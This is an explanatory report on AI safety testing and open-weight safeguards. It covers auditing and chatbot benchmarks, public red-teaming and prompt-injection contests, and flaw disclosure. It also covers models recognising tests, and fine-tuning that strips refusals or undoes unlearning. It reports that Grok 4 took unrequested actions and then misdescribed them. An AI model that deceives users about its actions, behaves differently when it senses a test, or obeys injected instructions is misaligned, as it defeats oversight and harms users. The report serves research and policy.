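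In Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), two auditors each ran 181 scenarios on every model, producing 362 transcripts per model, and three judges scored each transcript. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 did best. Grok 4 stood out for deceiving users. It took actions nobody had requested and then misdescribed them when the auditor asked about them.

Anthropic built the test on which its own model came joint first, and one of the auditors and one of the judges were Claude models. Using OpenAI and Google models alongside them reduced the risk of bias, but Anthropic still chose the scenarios. In May 2026 Anthropic handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs so that people would see its results as neutral. Anthropic has used Petri on every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, and the UK institute uses it to study whether models would sabotage AI research.

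AILuminate is closer to a standard exam. MLCommons, an association of companies and academics, built it because buyers and regulators wanted results they could compare. Publishing more tests had not made results comparable. *HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) cites a finding that researchers had published 102 safety benchmarks since 2018, but developers of leading models had used only 12 of them by March 2024.

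MLCommons tests chatbots on 12 kinds of hazard, including violent crime, self-harm and privacy. Each language has 12,000 public prompts for practice and 12,000 private ones for the official test. A group of specially trained models checks the replies, and the chatbot's grade depends on how it compares with a reference system. If the reference system broke the rules on 2% of prompts, the grades would work like this:

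| Grade | Share of replies that break the rules | Number in 12,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | Under 0.1% | Under 12 |
| Very Good | 0.1% to 1% | 12 to 120 |
| Good | 1% to 3% | 120 to 360 |
| Fair | 3% to 6% | 360 to 720 |
| Poor | Over 6% | Over 720 |

A "Very Good" chatbot could therefore give over a hundred harmful replies in one test. The test also uses single prompts, so it cannot detect harms that develop during a conversation, and it gives an incomplete picture of how chatbots respond to attackers. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that several leading models earned "Good" or "Very Good" under normal use, but every model tested did worse when users deliberately tried to get past its safeguards.

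MLCommons is now turning the benchmark into a service for companies that buy AI. Its *AILuminate Global Assurance* (2026) announced a programme backed by KPMG, Google, Microsoft and Qualcomm. Google and Microsoft also make models that the benchmark could grade, so the private prompts and published grading rules matter for its credibility.

| Tool | What it does | Who maintains it | Who uses it |
|---|---|---|---|
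| Inspect | Runs tests on a model and logs the results | UK AI Security Institute and Meridian Labs | The institute, Apollo Research and others |
| Petri | Has one model audit another in invented scenarios | Meridian Labs | Anthropic, UK AI Security Institute |
| AILuminate | Grades chatbots on standard prompts | MLCommons | Developers and buyers of chatbots |

### Red-teaming contests

Red teaming means trying to make a system fail so that its developers can fix the flaws. Companies do this with their own staff and hired experts. Since 2023, several have also let the public take part.

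The first large public event was at DEF CON, a hacker convention in Las Vegas, in August 2023. Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages* reports that 2,244 people tested models from eight developers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each person had 50 minutes to attempt 21 tasks, according to *Defcon Contest Highlights AI Security*. The *Generative Red Team Challenge Initial Data* records 164,208 messages in 17,469 conversations, or about nine messages per conversation. The event was a good way to introduce many people to red teaming, but few could investigate anything in depth.

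Gray Swan, an AI security company, ran a much larger contest from 8 March to 6 April 2025. The UK institute sponsored it along with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes how participants attacked AI agents, such as a medical assistant with access to patients' records, in 44 simulated settings. An attack succeeded if it made the agent break its rules, for example by revealing another patient's file. Automated judges made the first decision, and government experts could hear appeals.

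A second Gray Swan contest tested indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email, file or web page that an agent reads (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026, *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*). Success was harder this time because, in 32 of the 41 scenarios, the agent had to take the harmful action and also give the user a final answer with no sign that anything was wrong. The judges checked only the action in seven other scenarios and only the final answer in the remaining two.

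| | Agent contest, 2025 | Prompt injection contest, published 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Scenarios | 44 | 41 |
| Prizes | $171,800 | $40,000 |
| Attempts | About 1.8 million | 271,588 |
| Successes | Over 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Attempts per success | About 29 | About 31 |

Attacks sometimes succeeded against every model in both contests. For the first, *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* reports that attacks succeeded in an average of 12.7% of sessions. Participants could make many attempts per session, and the success rate per attempt was about 3.4%. Hidden instructions succeeded in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% for attacks typed directly into the chat. In the second contest, the success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

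These rates do not predict how often real attacks will work. Dziemian and colleagues call theirs an upper bound because participants could see the agent's earlier conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for. Still, successes kept rising in step with attempts until the contest ended, so participants had probably not run out of attacks. But the researchers removed only exact duplicates, so some later successes may have been reworded versions of earlier ones.

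Gray Swan has since made the contest a regular event. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), it ran again in April, June, July and August 2026. The company was also holding a three-week public bug bounty that paid people for flaws they found in the versions of agents that customers use. Reflection, the maker of Beam and one of the sponsors, calls this the largest and most realistic challenge of its kind so far.

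### What crowds find and what they miss

A company's red team concentrates on its own models, while a contest lets people try the same attack on many models. This testing revealed weaknesses shared by models from different companies. Dziemian and colleagues found general attack strategies that worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on several model families. In the 2025 contest, attacks that beat the more resistant models usually worked on less resistant ones too. More capable models were not consistently harder to attack, so companies cannot expect the problem to disappear as their models improve.

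The contests are weaker evidence that crowds find flaws unknown to the companies, because their totals count all successful attacks, including some the companies may already have known about and failed to prevent. But the many successful attacks on finished products show that in-house work had left a great deal unfixed.

Having many participants also does not guarantee many perspectives. Dziemian and colleagues found that a small number of skilled people disproportionately affected the results. Contests attract people who are good at breaking AI systems, but they may know little about domestic violence or how a benefits office works.

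Prizes also influence what participants look for. Nobody in these contests won money for showing that a chatbot was too cautious, so the contests would not have caught Pistilli's companion chatbot that refuses to discuss feelings. They are also unsuited to dangers that only specialists can judge, such as whether instructions for making a pathogen would work.

Harms that build up slowly need another method. Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues ran 48,540 simulated conversations with ten models for *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*. The models showed desirable behaviour in 68.7% of evaluations but avoided undesirable behaviour in only 53.1%. They were particularly poor at helping users learn for themselves. The benchmark measures only how models behave, so it would take a study of real users to show whether anyone learned less.

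### From a flaw report to a fix

A flaw found in a red-teaming contest is useful to a developer only if someone can reproduce it. A good flaw report gives the model and version, the prompts and replies, how often the problem occurs and who could be harmed. The developer then has to confirm the flaw, decide how serious it is, try to fix it and check that the fix worked.

DEF CON practised this process in August 2024. CSET's *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* (2024) explains that the organisers moved away from single prompts that made several models fail and focused on reporting flaws in one model. All participants used Inspect. A winner recounts in CSET's *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge* that participants looked for problems missing from the model card, the document in which a developer describes what a model should do and where it falls short.

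*To Err Is AI* (McGregor et al., 2024) describes a public red-teaming exercise in which 495 people looked for flaws in Ai2's open-source model Olmo. A panel from Olmo's safety programme judged their reports and paid participants who showed that the documentation needed to change. Correcting a model card is much easier than correcting a model, but it at least warns developers who are deciding whether to use the model.

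An earlier flaw report concerned a closed model, ChatGPT. In 2023 Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues discovered that a simple prompt could make it reproduce text from its training data, including people's contact details. They told OpenAI on 30 August and waited 90 days, a common practice in software security, before publishing on 28 November. OpenAI began blocking the prompt, but the researchers warned that the memorised text was still in the model and another prompt might retrieve it.

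Flaw reports also have to reach every company whose models share the flaw. If an attack works on models from four companies and the finder tells only one, customers of the other three remain exposed. Gray Swan partly solves this by giving each participating company the attacks on its own models and giving the UK and US institutes the full set. Someone who finds a flaw outside a contest has no equally simple way to tell every affected company.

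### Account bans, legal threats and safe harbour

Most AI companies' terms of service forbid users from bypassing safeguards. A researcher testing whether a chatbot will explain how to make a weapon sends much the same messages as someone who wants to make one, so the company's monitoring may not be able to distinguish between them. With Anthropic alone banning millions of accounts, some mistakes are inevitable, and losing an account can end a study.

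A company may also ban people whose findings embarrass it. In the winter of 2023–24, the film artist Reid Southen showed that the image generator Midjourney could produce near-copies of frames from well-known films. Midjourney banned Southen's account, then banned new ones Southen opened to continue the work.

Legal action is less likely but could do a researcher far more harm. US anti-hacking law punishes unauthorised access to computers, and a company might argue that breaking its terms makes access unauthorised. In 2022 the Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. That policy does not stop a company from suing, and it may not protect someone who tests for racial bias or bad medical advice instead of security flaws.

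In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed that AI companies protect people who test in good faith and follow rules for disclosing flaws. Companies would promise not to sue these testers (a legal safe harbour) and would not suspend their accounts (a technical safe harbour). Universities or other independent bodies could vet researchers in advance, and anyone suspended could appeal. Over 350 people signed an open letter in support.

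Attackers might call themselves researchers. Vetting would stop many of them, and the legal promise would not cover anyone who used a flaw to cause harm. But vetting would also exclude some capable testers who have no institution to vouch for them.

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes a standard form for reporting flaws, with rules for good-faith testing. It also proposes that companies accept reports of every kind of flaw, not only security bugs, and protect the people who send them. A shared centre would pass each report to every developer affected by the flaw.

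The proposals have had some success. OpenAI extended its own legal promise to academic safety research after reading a draft of the first paper. The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, adopts the proposals most clearly. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to give suitable outside evaluators free access to their most capable models. They also promise not to retaliate against them, legally or by technical means, for testing the models or publishing what they find.

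The evaluators must not disrupt the service, misuse personal data, endanger the public or use their findings to threaten anyone, and they must follow the company's disclosure procedure. The company can normally delay publication by at most 30 working days. The code is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed it, while Meta refused. The promise covers only evaluators whom the company has accepted, so someone like Southen, who tested without an invitation, could still lose an account.

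American law has changed less. In October 2024 the US Copyright Office declined to recommend exempting AI safety research from the ban on breaking digital locks. California's SB 53 protects employees of AI companies who report serious dangers and gives the public a way to report critical incidents to the state, but does not give outside testers a safe harbour.

### Tests that end up in the training data

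Once a test is public, its questions and answers can end up in the data used to train later models. A model may then score well because it has already seen the test.

Keeping some questions private also makes cheating easier to spot. If a chatbot broke the rules on 0.5% of AILuminate's public prompts and 3% of its private ones, MLCommons would have good reason to suspect that the chatbot had been trained on the public set. ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* (2026) describes a stricter approach by NIST, the US standards agency, in which developers submit models to a sealed environment for testing on data they cannot see. The program's first three tasks concern image analysis, not chatbot safety.

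Outsiders cannot check the quality of test questions that are kept private. Ai2's *BenchMIRT*, released in September 2026, examines a benchmark prompt by prompt to find out which abilities it actually measures. Independent researchers can do this only with questions they can read. Gray Swan partly avoids the choice between secrecy and outside review by planning new scenarios for each contest, so it matters less if old ones leak.

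New questions do not help if a model realises that it is taking a test. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), this has become more common, and dangerous abilities could go undetected as a result. Anthropic tried to make Petri more realistic by rewriting scenarios and rejecting implausible messages from the auditor. Together, these changes led to a median reduction of 47.3% in the rate at which Claude models showed awareness of being tested. That is a large improvement, but the figure counts only cases where the model mentions the test in its reasoning. Some models also began to overlook opportunities to misbehave, because these were less obvious in the more realistic scenarios.

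### Findings that are too dangerous to publish

A collection of working attacks helps both defenders and attackers. Dziemian and colleagues released the software for their test but only 95 of the 2,679 attacks in their benchmark. All 95 worked against the open-weight model Qwen and failed against every closed model in the contest. Researchers can ask Gray Swan to run the full benchmark for them. MLCommons also keeps the attacks in its jailbreak test private.

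The companies behind the closed models received the attacks on their models privately and could prepare defences, but the attacks on Qwen are public, and a small business using it may never learn this. Customers of closed models are therefore better protected than people who run Qwen themselves. It would be fairer to warn the main services that host Qwen and give them time to add filters before publishing the attacks.

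Some results should stay private for longer. A test showing that a model can help design a dangerous virus may need to include the design. Testers can still publish the method, the number of attempts and the success rate, and let a government institute check the details. Other people then have to trust the institute, but they have more evidence than a company's word.

### When the company decides what testers may see

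Even a skilled, independent tester depends on the company for access to a closed model. Kaiyom and colleagues noted in 2024 that specialist organisations had tested Anthropic and OpenAI models before release, but nobody else could confirm their results. The UK institute had published test results for five models without naming them.

Access has improved since then, but companies keep considerable control. After testing internal models, METR wrote a private report for each of the four companies, and each company could approve which of its non-public evidence METR used publicly. This lets companies protect legitimate secrets, including security weaknesses, but it could also let them remove the most embarrassing evidence. Readers would have trouble telling why evidence was left out.

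Contests give companies less control over the results. Staff from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta helped write the paper on the prompt injection contest, and Anthropic's model performed best. But participants did not know which model they were attacking, and the paper names the models that performed badly, including some from its sponsors. A company could still decline to take part next time, or submit a version with stronger safeguards than its customers get.

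Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, wants outside audits to become a requirement. He founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute in January 2026 to promote them (Fortune, *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*, 2026). The Singapore Consensus, an agenda for safety research (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), also calls for secure access for independent testers, especially to detect models that hide their abilities during a test. An auditor with a legal right to choose the model version, see its reasoning and publish the findings would depend much less on the company's goodwill.

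## Safeguards inside models that anyone can modify

Anyone who has downloaded a model's weights can test and change the model without its maker's permission. This includes changing any safety behaviour the maker trained into it. The risk comes from publishing the model, not from publishing a safeguard such as Llama Guard.

### What happens to each layer after release

Anyone who runs an open model can choose whether to use filters outside it. Casper and colleagues note that several developers, including IBM and Nvidia, have released safety classifiers to go with their open models. A school that runs one of these models can add the matching classifier, but someone who wants to write malware will leave it out.

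Once a model's weights are released, the developer can no longer see patterns of abuse or trace an incident back to its source, according to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026). They wrote the framework for Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, and Z.AI, the Chinese company behind the GLM models. A person who runs an open model at home has no account for the developer to watch. A company that hosts the model for paying customers can still monitor them, though customers who dislike this can change hosts.

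Labels on AI-generated content become unreliable too. A company can add a hidden mark to every image its servers produce, but Tse and colleagues point out that people who run the model themselves can leave the mark out, which makes fake images harder to identify.

A fix to an open model reaches only the people who install it. In April 2025, outsiders found that an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version for every user. It could not do this with gpt-oss-120b, an open model that people were downloading over 3 million times a month. Many applications rely on the same few open models, so one flaw can affect all of them at once.

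### How well refusal training survives

Refusal training stays in the weights until someone changes them. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) measured how well it survives deliberate changes. They tried nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion weights each. They then sent the models harmful requests and scored each answer from 0 to 1 by whether it complied and how specific and convincing it was.

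The researchers counted an attack only if the model kept at least 90% of its score on a general knowledge test, to exclude attacks that badly damaged the model. One version of Qwen3-8B complied with harmful requests after tampering, but its knowledge score had fallen from 59% to 18%, so its answers would have been of little use to a criminal.

For each of the 21 models, at least one kind of tampering raised the harm score above 0.74 and left the model's general abilities largely intact. Larger models did no better in a smaller follow-up test. Under the same attack, the 70-billion-weight version of Llama 3 scored 0.93 and the 8-billion-weight version scored 0.83. Some models had weak safeguards even before tampering, such as Mistral-7B-Instruct, which scored 0.64.

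On a closed service, the company can block an attack method once people start sharing it. With open weights, one person can remove the refusals and share the finished model. If one in 100,000 of gpt-oss-120b's monthly downloads went to someone with the skill and desire to do this, that would be about 30 people a month, and only one of them would have to upload a copy. A defence that stops average attackers but not the best ones therefore gives the public little protection.

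The size of the largest models is some protection, because changing and running them takes a lot of computing power and expertise. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, has nearly 3 trillion weights. In a compact format that uses half a byte per weight, they fill about 1.5 terabytes of memory, over 90 times the memory of the processor that runs Shieldstral. Tse and colleagues conclude that the risk from such models comes mainly from well-resourced groups.

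However, an attacker may not need to remove a model's safeguards. British and American government testers found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations during their evaluation, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*.

### When ordinary training weakens safety by accident

People usually fine-tune open models for harmless reasons. For example, a clinic might train one on its discharge letters to teach it the format. This can weaken the model's refusals even if the letters contain nothing dangerous. In tests by Hossain and colleagues, the chat version of Llama 3 8B had an average harm score of 0.35 after harmless training, far below its average of 0.85 after malicious training. But the clinic was not trying to change the refusals, so it would probably check whether the letters had improved and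 not whether the model still refused to help a patient plan an overdose.

Training a model on one subject can also affect its behaviour on others. *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) describes models that gave malicious advice on unrelated topics after researchers trained them to write insecure code. A developer who had changed only how a model writes code would have no obvious reason to test its medical advice.

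Companies that let customers fine-tune a closed model face the same problem, but they can test each new version and keep their filters in place. With an open model, whoever does the fine-tuning is responsible for this work. The clinic could run the same safety tests before and after fine-tuning, using a free tool such as Inspect, and add a separate classifier in case the model has become less likely to refuse harmful requests. Both steps cost little compared with the training, so a developer who means no harm has good reason to take them.

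### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Refusal training leaves dangerous knowledge in the model, where an attacker can uncover it. If the developer filters that knowledge out of the training data well, the attacker has to train the model on the subject from scratch.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested filtering training data to remove biology that could help someone develop a biological weapon. They worked at EleutherAI, a research group that develops open models, and the UK AI Security Institute. Their filter first searched each document for a list of specialised terms. About 92% of documents contained too few of these terms to raise concern and went straight into the training data. The researchers could then use a small classifier to select which of the remaining documents to keep. The filtering used less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model.

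The researchers trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on filtered and unfiltered versions of the same data. In the strictest version, they skipped the classifier and removed every document the word list had caught, which was over 8% of the total. This saved effort but removed many harmless documents.

The standard test could overstate what the models had learned. It has four answers per question, so guessing should score 25%, but a model that always picked the longest answer would score 46%. The researchers therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also used a version in which the model never saw the options side by side, and the filtered models did no better than chance on it. Their scores on unrelated subjects did not fall.

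The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing biology by training them on 305 million tokens (roughly 230 million words) of relevant scientific text. After 10,000 steps, each a small adjustment of the weights, the models still knew much less than an unfiltered one. Earlier defences had failed within several hundred steps, so filtering withstood more than ten times as many.

The result has several limits. The models were tiny by current standards; Kimi K3 is over 400 times as large. The questions tested knowledge related to biological weapons, not the ability to make one. The team was also testing its own method, and other defences have usually looked weaker once outsiders attacked them.

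Ten thousand steps may not be much of an obstacle either. The hostile training took about 17 hours on two high-end processors, and Casper and colleagues say that thousands of steps may cost an attacker only tens of dollars. Finding suitable training text could be harder than paying for computing, but they say it is unclear how much this would slow an attacker.

### When the user supplies the missing knowledge

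A model can use information in its prompt even if that subject was filtered out of its training data. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers and gave the models the relevant summary with each question. The filtered models answered well. A user could get the same effect by connecting a model to a search engine.

This may matter less than it seems, because anyone who can find the right paper can also read it without a model. But experts usually search better than novices, and the same may be true of models. Casper and colleagues know of no direct test of whether a large model that lacks knowledge of a subject is worse at researching it. Such a test would show how much protection filtering gives once models can use the web.

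O'Brien and colleagues also tried teaching the models false biology. They had Claude rewrite the dangerous documents to include errors, then mixed the rewritten versions into the training data. This gave no clear benefit over filtering alone, and the filtered models often scored higher on the test afterwards. The researchers suspect that even inaccurate biology made the models better at guessing.

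Filtering also has drawbacks for legitimate users. The tests of general ability left out virology because it overlaps with the material the filter removed, so they show that unrelated knowledge survived but don't measure how useful the model would be to a virologist. In the Singapore Consensus, Bengio and colleagues call for shared filters that keep weapons-related material out of training data. Working virologists could help improve such filters by pointing out harmless papers that a word list would remove.

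Sharing such a filter is also safer than sharing a classifier, because the filter is applied to the training data before the model is released, so attackers gain nothing by practising against it. Attackers may learn from its word list what was removed, but they still have to find the material and train the model on it. O'Brien and colleagues published both their filtering code and their models.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

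Hacking is harder to filter out than biology because the skills that help someone break into a program also help its owner repair it. Moonshot tried anyway with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it announced in October 2026 and whose weights it released in November. According to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026), a Reuters story, Moonshot removed cyber-related material from the training text and from the tasks the model practiced by trial and error, but kept the general programming material.

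Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results of Moonshot's own test, in which models try to exploit flaws in real software:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

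The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but the released model solved more than twice as many tasks as K3. Training without the cuts would have added 57 percentage points to K3's score, and the cuts prevented about a sixth of that gain. Much of the model's hacking ability probably came from its general programming skill, which Moonshot wanted to keep.

Moonshot also started from an existing model. Its Kimi website describes K3.1 Pro as K3 with much more training added. Leaving material out of the later training could limit what the model learned next, but it could not remove what K3 had already learned. Such filtering is weaker than that in *Deep Ignorance*, which trained its models from scratch. The scores are for the model as released, so they do not show how easily someone could restore the missing skill with further training.

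Moonshot said it did not want to release weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". If that frontier includes closed models, K3.1 Pro met the aim, because Moonshot says the model remains behind the best of them. The evidence is mixed for open models. DeepSeek's model did better on Moonshot's test, so someone looking for a hacking tool already had a stronger one by that measure. But the UK AI Security Institute ran K3.1 Pro on three simulated networks and found it comparable to Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, a closed model from June, and the first open-weight model to reach that level (*Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5*, 2026).

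Cutting explicit hacking material was still worthwhile if the model stayed nearly as useful to ordinary programmers. The developer accepted a lower score on something it could have advertised. This case also shows that such cuts are not enough to make a strong programming model safe to release.

### Unlearning

Unlearning is meant for models that already contain dangerous knowledge. The developer trains the finished model further to remove that knowledge, or at least keep the model from using it. This is much cheaper than filtering the data and retraining from scratch, and a community that did not train the original model could do it too.

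In circuit breaking, a well-known method, the developer runs harmful and harmless text through the model and trains it to scramble the internal activity that the harmful text produces while leaving the rest unchanged. In tests by O'Brien and colleagues, this worked about as well as filtering when nobody had tampered with the model. It also stopped models from answering when the researchers supplied the relevant text, which filtering did not.

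When the researchers trained these models on ordinary Wikipedia articles, however, the dangerous knowledge quickly came back, while the filtered models still lacked it. The clinic in the earlier example could therefore undo circuit breaking without knowing it was there.

A likely explanation is that later training hides knowledge more often than it erases it. O'Brien and colleagues quote a finding by Jain and colleagues that fine-tuning tends to add a thin "wrapper" around what a model can already do. More training can remove this wrapper. The *Second Key Update* reports that developers' unlearning methods have failed after fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples.

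Unlearning may still be useful alongside filtering. Models with both defences resisted some attacks better than models with either one alone. But no combination worked when the researchers both retrained the model and gave it the missing information.

### Training a model to resist tampering

Another approach trains a model to resist tampering. During training, the developer simulates an attack, checks what harmful behaviour it brings out, and adjusts the weights so that the same attack would achieve less. After many rounds, an attacker should need far more effort to change the model.

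A model that resists change may also become worse at everything else. Hossain and colleagues compared versions of Llama 3 8B that other researchers had defended. One used CRL, an extension of circuit breaking, and another used TAR, which trains against simulated tampering.

| Version of Llama 3 8B | Knowledge score before tampering | Worst harm score after tampering |
|---|---|---|
| No added defence | About 45% | 0.88 |
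| CRL | About 45% | 0.87 |
| TAR | About 18% | 0.76 |

CRL kept the model's knowledge and reduced the damage from harmless training, but it hardly slowed a determined attacker. TAR lowered the worst score, but the model lost more than half of its score on the knowledge test. Some of this loss came from answers in the wrong format, but most came from wrong answers. Few people would choose to run such a model, and an attacker could download the undefended one instead.

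The researchers then applied seven defences themselves to three different models. On two of the models, four of the defences changed the average harm score by at most 0.04 compared with no defence. Two others reduced Llama's knowledge score to under 10%, and it still gave harmful answers after tampering. None of the seven withstood the full set of attacks while keeping the model useful.

A defence called Booster worked better against weaker attacks. When only a small share of the training examples were harmful and the training was short, it reduced one model's harm score from 0.56 to 0.07. It had much less effect on another model, and it failed on all of them against full-strength tampering. Defences like this might protect a developer whose data accidentally include a few harmful examples, but they are not a good reason to release a dangerous model.

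*TamperBench* tested defences that make a model refuse, so its results do not extend to data filtering. In the Singapore Consensus, Bengio and colleagues call careful filtering "currently the safeguard hardest to strip out after release". That fits the evidence, but the sources are not fully independent, because Stephen Casper is an author of both *Deep Ignorance* and *TamperBench* and a lead writer of the Singapore Consensus.

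### What the research adds up to for developers

The August 2026 version of *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, which Casper also led, lists 16 unsolved problems. Casper and colleagues report that developers often claim their defences withstand thousands of hostile examples or more, but that the best defences have lasted only several hundred steps when other people attacked them. They conclude that enough training on enough data can undo any model's safeguards. Defences can therefore only make tampering harder, and nobody yet knows whether they can make it hard enough to matter.

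Someone will remove the model's refusals, so before release the developer has to test what it can do without them, as well as whether it refuses dangerous requests. Tse and colleagues add that the limit for acceptable abilities should be lower for an open model, since the developer will have no filters or account bans to rely on later.

Casper and colleagues read the documentation for ten of the most downloaded families of open models from 2025. The developers of six mentioned choosing training data with safety in mind, some in only a sentence or two. None mentioned training their models to resist tampering. Only OpenAI reported testing what its model, gpt-oss, could do after hostile training. Some developers may have done more than they wrote down, but people who download the models have no way to tell.

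### How many modified versions are in circulation

Casper and colleagues write that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. They give no exact count, and one would be hard to produce. The same modified model can appear under several names and file formats, which would inflate the total. The count would also leave out private copies and models that lost their refusals by accident.

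The number of versions is also a poor measure of harm, because a thousand unused models matter less than one that a criminal group uses every day. Some people want a model without refusals for good reasons, such as testing a classifier on realistic harmful text or writing crime fiction.

The evidence of harm is clearest for images, where people are using modified models and the purpose is clearly not research or fiction. The *Second Key Update* reports that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material.

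### What communities and hosting sites can do

Most people get open models from a few websites, above all Hugging Face. These sites can't control copies on private computers, but they can influence which versions are easy to find and what people know about them.

Documentation is the simplest place to start. Someone who uploads a modified model could state which model it came from, what they changed, and how it scored on the same safety tests before and after. A clinic choosing a model could then avoid a version whose refusals had become weaker, and other users could check the scores. People who removed the safeguards on purpose might lie or omit this information, so documentation would mainly help when safeguards were weakened by accident.

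Takedown rules deal with deliberate cases. Removing a model from a major site makes it much harder to get, even though existing copies survive. But Casper and colleagues note that hosting sites struggle to find models that break their rules, partly because people may upload thousands of new models in a day. Running a full set of safety tests on each would be expensive.

The rules also have to distinguish between kinds of models. A site should immediately remove any image generator it finds that someone has adapted to produce child abuse material. A small text model that doesn't refuse requests is a harder case, since banning it would inconvenience researchers and novelists and might do little to stop crime. A site could keep such models but leave them out of search results and require users to log in. The case for removal is stronger for a model with dangerous abilities in biology or hacking,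 though the site could still offer access to researchers who explain why they need it.

Tracing could show sites which models to check. Researchers have developed three main techniques:

- A developer can put a hidden mark in the weights that identifies the model. Current marks can disappear after ordinary changes, such as fine-tuning or compressing the model.
- A site can compare the weights of two models to see whether one came from the other. This is cheap for a single pair, but mapping all of Hugging Face would take millions of comparisons. It also works poorly when someone has merged several models.
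- A developer can produce a mathematical proof of how they trained a model, for instance that they left certain data out. This is still far too expensive for large models.

Comparing weights is the most practical of these for a hosting site. The site could check each upload against only the few dozen popular models that most people start from, giving priority to those with the most dangerous abilities. A skilled person could disguise a copy, but many uploaders probably wouldn't bother.

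The same records would help with repairs. If OpenAI found a serious flaw in gpt-oss, the site could identify the models built from it and write to their developers, as researchers successfully did with server operators after Heartbleed.

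## The case for central control over release, monitoring and recall

A hosting site can remove a dangerous model, but by then people have copies. Supporters of central control therefore want someone to have the authority to decide whether a model is safe before its developer releases the weights. They also want someone to monitor how people use powerful models and withdraw the ones that prove dangerous.

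### Control by companies and control by states

Companies and states can both exercise this authority, and they often disagree. A company controls its own models through its servers and terms of service, but a state can bind unwilling companies. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department's export controls led Anthropic to take down its two newest models, and Axios' *AI+ Government* described the result as effectively a licensing regime.

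Many people who favour state control do so because they distrust company control. In a letter to Senate leaders, the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation and others asked that the government, not AI companies, set binding safety standards (ARI, 2026). They complained that voluntary transparency goes only as far as the companies allow. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) quotes the California congresswoman as saying "No industry gets to police itself" when she presented a planned safety bill.

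Pistilli makes a similar complaint about corporate-only control, though she would give communities more of the power. A good argument for state authority therefore doesn't justify letting companies write and run their safeguards alone.

### Why anyone would need this authority

The argument for central control starts from the claim that some harms are severe and fall on people who had no say in the rules. If a support group writes a bad rule about self-harm, its own members suffer most, and they can change it, but if a group runs a model that helps someone make a pathogen, people in other countries may die. The group could not accept that risk on their behalf, however fairly it voted.

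Few harms are of this kind. The FRONTIER Act, a bill before the US Congress, gives one definition. Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets the threshold at 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident that involves help with a weapon, a serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model that escapes control. Pistilli's companion chatbot that won't discuss feelings is far below this threshold, so the argument gives no reason to take decisions about it away from users.

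The next premise is that nobody can recall published weights. Tse and colleagues call open release "one-directional" because a developer can publish a closed model later but can't withdraw one it has already published. If a developer is unsure whether a model is safe, waiting delays users' access, while a mistaken release is permanent.

This premise applies much less strongly to safeguards. A developer can't recall copies of a published filter either, but a service that learns its filter no longer works can replace it.

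The last premise is that only someone with authority can hold back a release or bind developers who do not volunteer. Suppose ten developers each build a model that is too dangerous to publish, and each has a 90% chance of recognising this. The chance that at least one of them publishes is:

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65

Careful developers can't fix this by being careful, because the least cautious developer decides the outcome. A law that reliably stopped nine of the ten would reduce the chance to 10%, so a state could achieve a lot without reaching everyone. But if the tenth developer is abroad and intends to publish regardless of the test results, the law only delays publication.

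The case for central control is weakest when it comes to foreign developers. Hedlin (2026) points out in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese, and American law has little power over the companies that make them. State control would work best if the main AI-producing countries agreed on it, but they have not.

### Thresholds for release

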